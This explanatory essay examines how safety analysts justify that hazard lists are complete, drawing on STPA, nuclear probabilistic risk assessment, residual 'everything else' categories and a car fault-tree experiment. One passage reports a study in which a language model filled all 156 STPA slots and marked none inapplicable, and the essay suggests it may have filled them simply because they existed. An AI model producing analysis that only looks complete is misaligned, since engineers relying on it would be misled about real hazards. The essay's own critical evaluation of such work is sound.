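In seven of the 16 contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. These contexts have at least one rupture or leak and inadequate cooling from the other systems. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses may not have considered these situations for this valve. Existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. Thomas provisionally proposed leaving the valve open if only the tube had ruptured, which would keep the reactor cool but contaminate the secondary cooling system, and closing it in the other six contexts. Experts would have to review this proposal, but they would at least know about the conflict.

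Enumeration is useful here because people tend to think about a rupture or a loss of cooling, and a table makes them consider both at once. It doesn't prevent clerical errors, though. The printed table for leaving the valve open lists one context twice and omits another, presumably because of a misprint, which software would have avoided.

The choice of variables matters more. The plant's four hazards are a release of radioactive materials, an excessive reactor temperature, equipment operating beyond its limits, and a reactor shutdown. None mentions a tube, a pipe or a backup cooling system. Thomas derived the variables from the hazards and a description of the plant. The formal definition changed accordingly, from variables "referenced in" the hazards in the 2012 version to variables "relevant to" them in the 2013 version. Reading the hazards is enough to check which variables they reference,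 but checking which variables are relevant requires knowledge of the plant.

If Thomas had not thought to include the other cooling systems, there would have been eight contexts. Closing the valve would have been hazardous only when nothing had ruptured or leaked, and leaving it open would have been hazardous in the other seven. The table would have been complete for its three variables, but it would have shown none of the seven conflicts.

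### Loss scenarios

Once analysts know which control actions are unsafe, they look for reasons those actions might occur and for ways a hazard could arise even when the controller gives the right command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these possibilities into four classes by the part of the control loop that goes wrong. The examples below concern the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines must not shut down while it is in the air.

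| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Controller | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller orders a shutdown anyway |
| Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the input does not adequately show it, and the controller orders a shutdown |
| Control path | The controller does not order a shutdown, but the engines receive a shutdown command |
| Controlled process | The engines receive no shutdown command, but stop anyway |

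Thomas says that this structure can enable mathematical proofs of coverage. For a single command, three questions are enough to put every case of engines stopping in the air into one of the four classes. Did the engines receive a shutdown command? If they did, did the controller send it? If so, did the controller's input correctly show that the lander was in the air? The distinction between the controller and feedback classes is less clear when a controller has several inputs and only some of them are right, but every such case still falls into at least one of the two.

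The lander shows why it helps to work through all four classes. False signals from the landing legs suggest a feedback problem, which engineers might have addressed by improving the sensors. The controller class leads to a different remedy: requiring that the software not shut off the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas points out that the real software lacked this requirement and that this contributed to the crash.

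A hazard that does not resemble the result of any command, such as the rupture of a corroded hot-water tank, is harder to fit into the analysis. No command to the gas valve would have the same effect, so analysts who generate scenarios only from those commands would miss it. They could include it by adding to the control structure an inspector who is responsible for replacing the tank when its wall gets thin, but someone first has to realise that the wall needs inspecting.

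Within each class, the list of causes is open-ended. Leveson and Thomas list reasons an aircraft's brake unit might fail to detect that the aircraft has landed, including wheels sliding on a wet runway, a delay in processing the wheel speed, conflicting signals in a crosswind and failed sensors, and they end the list with "Etc." The crosswind example is realistic. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

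The newer process narrows the search for causes but doesn't guarantee that analysts will find them all. Thomas requires analysts to consider both causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. This split is also exhaustive, but it doesn't identify any particular cause. For a quick analysis, Thomas suggests asking people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes in one project. For a more rigorous one, analysts can go through a general model of a controller and ask about its responsibilities, how it makes decisions, its beliefs about the process, how it interprets inputs, its internal state and the inputs themselves. That list also ends with "Etc.", and Thomas labels the examples from real projects "not a checklist". The 2013 version has the same limit. A program can generate the scenario "open-door command provided but door does not open", but a person has to suggest a cause,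 such as a fire that has disabled the motor.

Leveson and Thomas therefore claim too much in their introduction when they say that STPA covers software and human operators, "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". The method does provide a place for software errors and human mistakes, which many older analyses lacked, but it doesn't guarantee that analysts will put the right ones there.

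### How well analysts do in practice

Thomas's 2024 presentation lists 14 applications of the four-class process, from a nuclear analysis in 2016 to a collaboration with Google in 2024. Thomas reports that the process identified critical scenarios and causes in every application that people had previously overlooked. This is evidence in its favour, although a second look at a complicated system may find something new whatever the method. A fairer test would give another team the same time with the old process. The results also imply that the earlier work on all of these systems was incomplete, and they give no reason to think that the new process has found everything. Thomas acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach, and says it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

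Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that older methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. She says STPA finds the failures that those methods find, along with design flaws, software flaws and poor management decisions. She calls it much more effective for complex systems full of software, based on experience mostly in aviation, defence and the car industry. She admits that scientists have made very few comparisons with HAZOP, the usual method in chemical plants, which looks for deviations such as "no flow". In the published comparisons, the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often inexperienced.

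The comparison she considers most scientific, by Jamal and colleagues (2022), avoids that problem. It covers a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Both teams included people with more than a decade of experience in their method, and neither knew about an incident that later occurred there. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a supply of seal gas when another part of the plant tripped, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

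That is an impressive result for one plant, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP was done before the plant started up, and the STPA was done after an incident that the HAZOP had missed. On that incident, STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. Researchers would need to choose plants before knowing what had gone wrong in them to find out which method misses less overall. Leveson herself calls for more comparisons, including tests of trained analysts' performance.

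In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, Failure Mode and Effect Analysis and STPA to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but also took the most time. The extra time is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA had turned out much cheaper than traditional methods. The students' inexperience may explain the difference, since Leveson says the savings appear particularly once people have experience with the method. The experiment measured how many requirements beginners found, and its sample is too small to show much about professionals.

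Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, examined whether the same analyst would produce the same results twice, which none of these comparisons shows. Participants applied STPA or one of two other whole-system methods on two occasions. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates correct detections from misses and false alarms, to measure how stable the results were and how well they agreed with an external standard. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, as were those of the other two methods, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

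The four categories were presumably the same on both occasions, so the instability must have come from what the analysts put into them or from the earlier steps. Completeness by construction does not prevent such instability. A weak validity score may also partly reflect gaps in the standard, however. In Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, which studied one of the other two methods, Net-HARMS, an expert reviewed the participants' false alarms, and some looked like credible risks that the standard had left out. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses. If the same is true of STPA, several people who work independently and then combine their lists would miss less than one person would.

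*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares language models from five vendors on standard STPA of three hardware systems, and finds that their thoroughness varied more than threefold. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the STPA tool itself. A conventional program created one slot for each combination of controller, command and category, which gave 156 slots, enough for 39 commands with four categories each. The model linked every slot to a hazard, and every unsafe control action had a safety constraint. The paper calls this chain "closed by construction".

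The model marked no slots as inapplicable, though Leveson and Thomas expect some to be empty. For example, a command that simply switches a unit off has no duration, so it cannot stop too soon. All 39 commands may really have had four ways to be unsafe, but the model may also have filled each slot because it was there.

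## How do nuclear analysts justify a list of initiating events?

Unlike fault trees and STPA, a nuclear risk assessment also works forward from a list of *initiating events*, such as a burst pipe or a loss of mains power. For each one, analysts estimate how often it happens and how likely the plant's safety systems are to handle it. An event missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is.

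The method's full name is probabilistic risk assessment. A Level 1 assessment stops at *core damage*, when the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to the effects on people and land. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has carried out a Level 3 study of a plant with two pressurised-water reactors, as it stood in 2012. In such a reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. For Level 1, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) lists 36 initiating events for one reactor running at power. Separate volumes cover fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and shutdown periods.

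### From a disturbance to a damaged core

An *event tree* starts with one initiating event and branches at each point where a safety function may work or fail. After an ordinary disturbance, such as an unexpected shutdown of the turbine, the branching points in the NRC study are roughly these:

1. Does the reactor shut down?
2. Do the valves on the steam side close when they should?
3. If relief valves on the reactor's cooling circuit have opened, do they close again?
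4. Do the seals on the main coolant pumps stay cool and intact?
5. Does water keep carrying heat away from the core?
6. If the pump seals are leaking more than usual, is the plant still safe after 72 hours?

Six yes-or-no questions allow up to 64 paths, although many end early. If the reactor fails to shut down, for example, the analysis moves to a separate tree. Each path ends in a safe state, a transfer to another tree, or core damage. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probabilities of the failures along each path.

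The core damage frequency is then a sum over the list:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often initiating event $i$ happens per year and $p_i$ is the probability that core damage follows. Forgetting a component in a fault tree makes one $p_i$ slightly wrong. Forgetting an initiating event deletes a whole term, along with every path in its tree, and nobody checks whether the safety systems could handle it.

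Rare events can matter as much as common ones. By the study's estimates, the 36 events together happen a little less than once a year, and nearly four fifths of these occurrences are turbine trips, reactor trips and other routine transients. A loss of the nuclear service cooling water is expected about once in 30,000 years. Yet according to an NRC overview of the project (2023), losses of this water and of off-site power dominate the core damage frequency from internal events. The emergency diesel generators depend on the same water, so losing it starts an accident and disables some of the equipment meant to stop one. Analysts who listed only events that operators had seen would probably omit this loss.

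### Working down from a release

Analysts therefore need a way to find initiating events that nobody has experienced. One is the *master logic diagram*. In *PRA Methodology Overview*, Apostolakis (2006) describes it as a hierarchy of the ways a system can be disturbed and recommends it as a check on completeness. The diagram begins with an end state, and its top levels usually concern functions rather than equipment.

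For a pressurised-water reactor, the top event could be a large release of radioactive material. Analysts can first divide this event by the source of the material. The NRC study covers the reactors, spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, but leaves out fresh fuel, radioactive waste and minor sources such as calibration devices. EDF Energy's Level 1 assessment of the UK EPR, a newer pressurised-water design, covers accidents in every operating mode, but only those involving the reactor core.

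The next level concerns the three barriers that a release from the core has to get past. Metal cladding encloses the material in the core, the reactor's cooling circuit encloses the cladding, and a containment building encloses the circuit.

Below the barriers come the functions that protect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2011), names three fundamental ones: controlling reactivity (which determines how fast the chain reaction runs), removing heat from the core, and confining radioactive material. The first two keep the cladding from overheating, and here the diagram can borrow a proof from physics. Let $P$ be the heat produced in the fuel and $Q$ the heat removed from it, with intended values $P_0 = Q_0$. The fuel heats up only if $P > Q$. But

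$$P \le P_0 \ \text{ and } \ Q \ge Q_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \le P_0 = Q_0 \le Q,$$

so the fuel can overheat only if it produces more heat than intended or loses less heat than intended. The same argument works after shutdown, when radioactive decay still produces heat. No third possibility exists as long as energy is conserved, which is a better guarantee than most branches of a fault tree enjoy. It covers only overheating, though. A heavy object dropped on the fuel could break the cladding without warming it, so mechanical damage needs a separate branch.

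Physics is less useful for dividing the lower levels of the diagram. Heat removal falls short if coolant escapes, stops circulating or cannot transfer its heat elsewhere, and failures of pipes, pumps, valves or their power supplies can cause any of these. Analysts can stop dividing a category once all its events require the same plant response, because a single event tree can then represent them all. The 36 events in the NRC study fit into such a diagram as follows.

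| What goes wrong | Initiating events in the NRC study | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant escapes from the reactor's cooling circuit | Large, medium and small breaks; rupture of the reactor vessel; rupture of a steam-generator tube; leaks into connected systems | 10 |
| The steam side no longer removes heat normally | Loss of main feedwater; loss of the condenser; steam or feedwater line breaks in two locations | 4 |
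| Electrical power fails | Four kinds of off-site power loss; loss of particular supplies inside the plant | 14 |
| Another supporting system fails | Two cooling-water systems; compressed air for instruments; water supply to the pump seals | 4 |
| The plant trips, or a safety system starts without need | Turbine trip; reactor trip; accidental safety injection; other transients | 4 |

The diagram includes events in which the fuel produces too much heat, but none of the 36 entries on the list has that name. These events fall under "other transients", which covers 17 coded types of event, including power excursions and imbalances in reactivity control. The entry's frequency includes only events with one of those 17 codes, so it is not a catch-all despite its name. A steam-line break also belongs partly under "too much heat", because it cools the reactor's water at first, and in this type of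 reactor colder water speeds up the chain reaction.

An exhaustive division can also group together events that need different analysis. Every hole in the cooling circuit has some size, so "small, medium or large" covers them all. But if a hole leads into a low-pressure system that runs outside the containment building, radioactive material can escape without passing through the last barrier. The study estimates that these leaks are roughly a hundred times rarer than small breaks. They still account for most of the risk of early deaths near the plant, though that risk is extremely small. If the study had sorted breaks by size alone, its list would have been complete, but it would have used the wrong event tree for these leaks.

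### Checking the list by other routes

Because the lower branches depend on judgement, analysts compare the diagram with lists obtained in other ways. In a failure-mode analysis, they ask for each system whether losing it would force the reactor to shut down. This is a more natural way to discover that an electrical panel matters than starting from "too little heat removed". The NRC study's list includes the loss of two 120-volt panels at once. It has an entry for each of the six possible pairs of the four panels, A to D, so this part of the list is complete by construction. But listing every pair cannot show whether pairs are the right thing to count, which depends on the plant's wiring.

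Operating experience is the best check that a list includes the common initiating events. Hunter and colleagues searched the event reports that US plants file with the NRC and found 75 total losses of feedwater in about 1,090 years of pressurised-water reactor operation, and 57 losses of the condenser in about 975 years. Someone would have noticed if a disturbance that frequent were missing from the list.

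Experience is much less informative about rare events. When there were too few events to estimate a separate rate for each plant, the study used a standard statistical formula:

$$\hat f = \frac{n + 0.5}{T},$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $T$ the years of operation. Two accidental safety injections in 804 years give 0.0031 per year. The industry data contain no leaks into connected systems at all, and for these the estimate is 0.00037 per year, which is what the formula gives for no events in about 1,360 years.

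An initiating event that nobody has listed and that has never happened would get the same frequency, 0.00037, on the same evidence. If it always led to core damage, it alone would contribute more than five times the study's whole core damage frequency for internal events and floods, which is 0.000065. Nobody thinks such an event is likely to exist, but that judgment has to be based on an understanding of the plant, because the record is too short to rule the event out.

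Analysts also consult generic lists and assessments of similar plants. Hunter and colleagues adopted essentially the same initiating events as the plant's owner, after checking a peer review of the owner's model and comparing the model with the NRC's own standardised model of the plant. Two models of one plant, built by people with similar training, could easily omit the same event, although their agreement is reassuring. Some entries go back decades. For example, the frequency for a rupture of the reactor vessel, one in ten million per year, comes from the NRC's standardised models and resembles a value from 1975.

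After later reviews, the analysts changed the event trees substantially, adding, for example, relief valves that stick open and tube ruptures caused by a steam-line break. The list of initiating events apparently changed much less. It may already have been good after decades of work on this type of reactor. But it is also easier for a reviewer to ask what else could go wrong after a pipe breaks than to think of a new way for an accident to start.

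The study then checked its frequencies against industry averages, counting an estimate as consistent if it fell within the industry's 90% uncertainty range. This exposed some doubtful estimates. The estimate for losing the water supply to the pump seals was higher than a record with no such events would suggest, and 99% of it came from one combination of a pump failure and an operator error. The estimates for breaks in the cooling circuit and losses of off-site power were taken from the industry averages, so Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them was uninformative. Checking frequencies also can't reveal whether an event is missing from the list.

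Standards make such checks routine but not conclusive. The American standard for these assessments requires a peer review and an account of the uncertainties. It specifies what analysts must do but not how, according to the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). The IAEA's international counterpart, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), consists of recommendations that do not bind member states.

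### What the Lewis review doubted

The reactor study WASH-1400 pioneered this combination of event trees and fault trees in 1975. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study in 1978, thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty.

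The reviewers listed "nagging issues about completeness" among the reasons WASH-1400's probability might be too low. For example, after reading the critics' comments, they remained unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. But the study also did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which made its estimates too pessimistic. These errors might have cancelled out, but nobody could show that they had.

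The NRC's newer study supports the reviewers about fires. At its reference plant, the calculated core damage frequencies per year are:

| Source of the accident | Plant as it was in 2012 | With newer pump seals and backup equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 0.000065 | 0.000027 |
| Internal fires | 0.000061 | 0.000053 |
| Earthquakes | 0.000011 | 0.0000085 |
| High winds | 0.000014 | 0.0000048 |
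| Total | 0.00015 | 0.000093 |

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 0.0001 per year. The 2012 plant is above it, but leaving out fires, just one class of initiating event, would have lowered the total to 0.00009, slightly below the benchmark. The table shows that fires can be a substantial part of the risk. Their share also grows as other risks shrink, from about two fifths in the first column to more than half in the second. The table does not show how wrong WASH-1400 was, because this is a different plant from those in that study and the methods have since improved.

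One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further than the others and doubted that analysts could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His doubt is hard to dismiss, because experience alone supports only a fairly loose upper limit, and a much lower calculated frequency is credible only if the list contains nearly everything important. Confidence that the list is that complete has to come from knowledge of how reactors work.

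Having the right items on the list was not enough either. WASH-1400 had identified transients, small breaks and human errors as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. About six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater. A relief valve then stuck open, acting as a small break, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

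### Known and unrecognised omissions

Drouin and colleagues separate uncertainty due to chance, which the model's probabilities already represent, from uncertainty due to limited knowledge. They divide uncertainty due to limited knowledge into three types.

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in the model. The best estimate from the two accidental safety injections is 0.0031 per year, with a 90% range of 0.0007 to 0.0069. Analysts can describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation.

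*Model uncertainty* arises when there are several reasonable ways to represent something and no agreement about which is best. For example, there are competing models of how the seals on a coolant pump behave after losing their cooling. Analysts usually choose one model, then try the alternatives to see whether the decision would change.

*Completeness uncertainty* concerns contributors to risk that are missing from the model. Some are known omissions. The NRC study deliberately excludes sabotage and terrorism, and some plants have never had an earthquake assessment. Analysts may also leave something out because they believe it is negligible, or because nobody agrees on how to model it, as with ageing equipment and the quality of a plant's management. Other omissions are unrecognised. Drouin and colleagues point out that a gap in scope is not itself an uncertainty. Analysts may know that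 a plant has no earthquake assessment and still be uncertain how much risk one would have revealed.

The boundary between known and unrecognised omissions is less clear in practice. NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) illustrates "unknown unknowns" with the Davis-Besse plant, where concentrated boric acid had severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. But the course also describes cases in which engineers had identified boric acid leaks and badly underestimated the corrosion, because they made wrong assumptions about the leak or its surroundings. They knew about the acid and the steel, but their reason for not worrying was wrong. If analysts record such reasons, later reviewers can test them.

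### What regulators do about the remainder

Analysts can use a *bounding analysis* to justify leaving a known event out of the detailed model. They multiply a pessimistic estimate of how often the event happens by a pessimistic probability that core damage follows, and leave the event out if the product is small enough. For external hazards at existing US reactors, the usual limit is one in a million per year. A hazard can also be left out if it happens less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a one-in-ten chance of damaging the core, which multiplies out to the same limit.

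The NRC has used such screening widely. The study above includes only four types of leak path into connected systems, because the analysts judged the others negligible. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC (2016) reviewed natural hazards at US plants and screened out all but four groups: high winds, extreme temperatures, drought and low water, and snow and ice. Earthquakes and floods were already under separate review. Small omissions add up, though. A hundred hazards that each fell just under the limit could together reach 0.0001 per year, the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes.

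Analysts also cannot do a bounding analysis of an omission they haven't recognised, so Drouin and colleagues turn to other protections for these, such as safety margins. This fits the NRC's general policy of making "risk-informed" decisions, which treat the calculated risk as one consideration, rather than "risk-based" decisions, which would rest on it alone. When a plant's owner proposes a change, the NRC applies five principles. The plant must still meet the regulations or have an explicit exemption, keep its defence in depth, and keep its safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and someone must monitor the results.

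Safety margins help because they don't depend on the cause of a problem. If engineers treat a battery as empty while it still holds some charge, the spare charge can meet extra demand whether or not they predicted the fault that caused it.

*Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to a release. A containment building can hold back radioactive material whatever damaged the core. ÚJV Řež, a Czech nuclear research company, has updated an IAEA method for checking that the layers are comprehensive. The method works down from the usual five levels of defence to the physical barriers that each level must keep intact. But an unforeseen event may defeat several layers at once. For example, an earthquake shakes the whole plant, and a leak into a connected system can bypass the containment.

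Monitoring helps most when trouble develops slowly. Inspectors who look in the right place can find a corroding vessel lid before it fails, but a sudden event may give no warning. The limit on risk increases can also miss problems, because the increase is calculated only from listed accidents. A change that made an unlisted accident more likely could therefore appear to add no risk.

These protections are sensible, and without them safety would depend far more on the list being complete. However, none of them comes with a calculation of how much protection is enough. Engineers can calculate the margin needed only for faults they have specified, so the margin for unspecified faults is a matter of policy.

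### Reactors with little operating experience

Most of this evidence comes from a type of reactor with a long record. Designers of newer types have much less evidence and may need the results more. Hunter and colleagues note that future applicants, including those with reactors not cooled by ordinary water, may rely heavily on similar assessments to establish the basis for their licences.

The formula for rare events gives poor estimates when there is little operating experience. The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran in the late 1960s for the equivalent of about one and a half years at full power. For an event that never happened there, the formula gives $0.5/1.5$, or once every three years. That estimate is useless for any event that matters, so frequencies for a new molten-salt reactor would have to come from component data and engineering models.

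Generic lists of initiating events don't transfer well to molten-salt reactors whose fuel is dissolved in the hot salt. These reactors have no cladding to fail, and their fuel is already liquid in normal operation, so core damage can't serve as the end state. A master logic diagram works better because analysts can start with a release and work down. The argument about heat still holds, since energy is conserved in salt too, but the parts to protect are now the vessel and pipes. Dividing the release by source becomes more important because radioactive gases leave the salt and collect in a separate treatment system, which could leak while the reactor is at a normal temperature. Analysts who copied a list from a water-cooled plant might miss this. The diagram gives them a reason to look for it, but they still need to know where the gases go.

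Even a modest change from existing designs can make it harder to justify what the list omits. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) examines newer reactors for Westinghouse, which designs them. Its example is the AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor with a calculated core damage frequency from internal events of about $4\times10^{-7}$ per year. Under US guidance, analysts should adjust the screening limit to the plant's overall risk. For a plant with a core damage frequency around $10^{-6}$, the limit falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, and analysts can no longer easily exclude hazards that they can ignore at older plants.

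For solar flares, Fiely and colleagues start with storms stronger than the one in March 1989, which they expect about once in 50 years. Such a storm could cut off the plant's outside power, after which the chance of core damage is about one in a million. This gives a core damage frequency of about $2\times10^{-8}$ per year. A flare larger than any in the past 400 years might also disable the control systems. Because there are no such flares to count, they estimate the frequency as $0.5/400$, using the same formula as the NRC study. This adds about $10^{-9}$, bringing the total to about twice the new limit.

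Fiely and colleagues calculate a core damage frequency from meteorites that is more than six times the limit. They combine the frequency of impacts of each size with the area over which the blast would exceed 100 miles per hour, and assume that any plant within that area suffers core damage. About half of the total comes from objects between 25 and 50 metres across, which are fairly common and can still flatten a wide area. They also cite a frequency of $1.4\times10^{-6}$ per year for a supereruption at Yellowstone, so plants in the region could not dismiss that hazard on frequency alone.

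These hazards were no rarer at the older plants, and they matter more to the result now only because engineers have reduced the other risks. Fiely and colleagues consider the extra analysis a poor use of engineers' time. They have a good case if the aim is to protect the public, because a risk of $10^{-8}$ per year is no worse at a safe plant than at a less safe one. But the analysis matters if the owner wants people to believe the figure of $4\times10^{-7}$, because leaving out meteorites would understate it by about 15% on these admittedly pessimistic estimates.

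One of their proposals is to set the limit at 1% of the risk from all hazards, including fires and earthquakes, instead of 1% of the risk from internal events. For the AP1000, the limit would then be about $2\times10^{-8}$. This would be of limited help, because the simple estimate for solar flares would still be right at the limit and the estimate for meteorites would be about three times the limit.

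Another proposal is to exclude events so destructive that the reactor would hardly add to the harm, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across. This changes the losses counted from deaths that follow a reactor accident to deaths that the reactor adds to a disaster. The choice is reasonable, but the assessment should state it, because a list that is complete for the added deaths may not be complete for all deaths that follow a reactor accident.

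## What does an "everything else" category add?

Nuclear regulators protect against unlisted accidents with safety margins and layers of protection, which are not part of the list. Analysts can also include such accidents in the list by adding an entry for everything else. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed this *residual category* in reply to critics of WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study. The critics argued that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of accident scenarios, so however careful the work, they would still worry about scenarios that nobody had thought of.

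### Completing a list by definition

Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each line of the answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set:

$$R=\{(s_i,p_i,x_i)\},\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. The scenarios are really categories, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. So one more category, $s_{N+1}$, can hold every scenario that is not in the other $N$. Kaplan and Garrick call the extended list "logically complete".

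The proof takes one line. If $S$ is the set of all scenarios, then

$$s_{N+1}=S\setminus(s_1\cup\dots\cup s_N)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s_1\cup\dots\cup s_{N+1}=S.$$

This holds for any system and any choice of named scenarios, including none. Someone who knew nothing about reactors could make a complete list of reactor accidents with the single entry "everything".

Other lists that are exhaustive by logic are more useful than one with an "everything else" category. A fault-tree analyst who asks whether device D had an input also relies on logic alone to make the list complete, but an engineer can measure whether D has an input. No instrument on the reactor can measure whether an accident belongs in the "everything else" category, because that depends on what the analysts happened to write down.

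The category therefore gives engineers little to work with. Inverting it into an STPA safety constraint gives "no other hazard may occur", which nobody knows how to implement or write a pass-or-fail test for. Nobody is naturally responsible for the category either, in the way that an aircraft's crew are responsible for deciding when to brake.

Leveson and Thomas ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions. The ban guards against this emptiness, because "an unsafe state" is an "everything else" category that covers every hazard without identifying any. But it also leaves the list with no entry to show that something may be missing, so analysts have to record that elsewhere.

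### Evidence from accidents that have not happened

Kaplan and Garrick concede that their extra category looks like a logical trick, but they think it achieves a little more by replacing an emotional question about what nobody has thought of with a quantitative one about the probability of $s_{N+1}$. They also point out that analysts always have evidence that no scenario in the category has ever happened, because if one had, they would have added it to the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much this should change the probability of $s_{N+1}$.

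Suppose unlisted accidents happen at random with frequency $\phi$ per reactor-year. The probability of seeing none in $T$ reactor-years is $e^{-\phi T}$. Over 1,000 reactor-years, this is about 0.00005 if they happen once in 100 reactor-years and about 0.9 if they happen once in 10,000, so an uneventful record is again weak evidence about rare accidents.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the count is zero by construction. Suppose four accidents in those 1,000 years had surprised analysts, who then added each one to the list. The revised category would again have no occurrences, and the NRC's formula for rare events would give a frequency of $0.5/1000$, or 0.0005 per year. Counting the four surprises would give $4.5/1000$, nine times as much. The right answer may lie in between, since adding the four scenarios did shrink the category. But to judge how much a list omits, an analyst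 needs to know how often accidents fell outside its earlier versions, and Kaplan and Garrick's argument discards that information.

Their method also leaves the triplet incomplete, because it gives a frequency for the unlisted scenarios but no damage $x_{N+1}$. Someone has to assume how bad an unimagined accident would be before the category can be placed on the curve of probability against damage, which Kaplan and Garrick regard as the real description of risk.

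They also reply to the critics that incompleteness can't count against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That is true, but the omissions may differ in size. Analysts probably miss less about a technology with a long accident record than about a new one.

### The car that won't start

People tend to underestimate the size of a residual category. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that fails to start, and described the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

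The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays fell under each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

If people had noticed what was missing, they would have added the probability of the removed branches to "all other problems". The group with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. A group that saw none of the first three branches should have given 46.8% to other problems, but the students who saw that shortened tree gave 14.0%. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

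| Participants | Number | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This seems slightly harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics assigned "other problems" about half of what they should have, and the students assigned less than a third. But 16 mechanics are too few to draw much from that difference, and their result still gives reason to doubt that experts reviewing a hazard list will fully account for what it omits.

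The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on how the tree is drawn, but not which estimates are right, because the "share due" comes from other participants' answers rather than records of real breakdowns. A second study repeated the finding and added the more worrying result that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

### Why the unlisted causes seem unlikely

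Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation. They suppose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

If $A$ means the same as "$A_1$ or $A_2$", ordinary probability theory requires that both wordings be equally likely. In support theory, spelling out the parts can increase the support:

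$$s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2).$$

"All other problems" is about as unspecific as a description can be, so it receives little support. The car experiment fits this well. In the full tree, students judged other problems 30% as probable as the battery. In the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, the figure was 32%, although other problems now included those three kinds of fault. In the tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, the probability given to other problems grew more, but still far too little to cover the missing branches.

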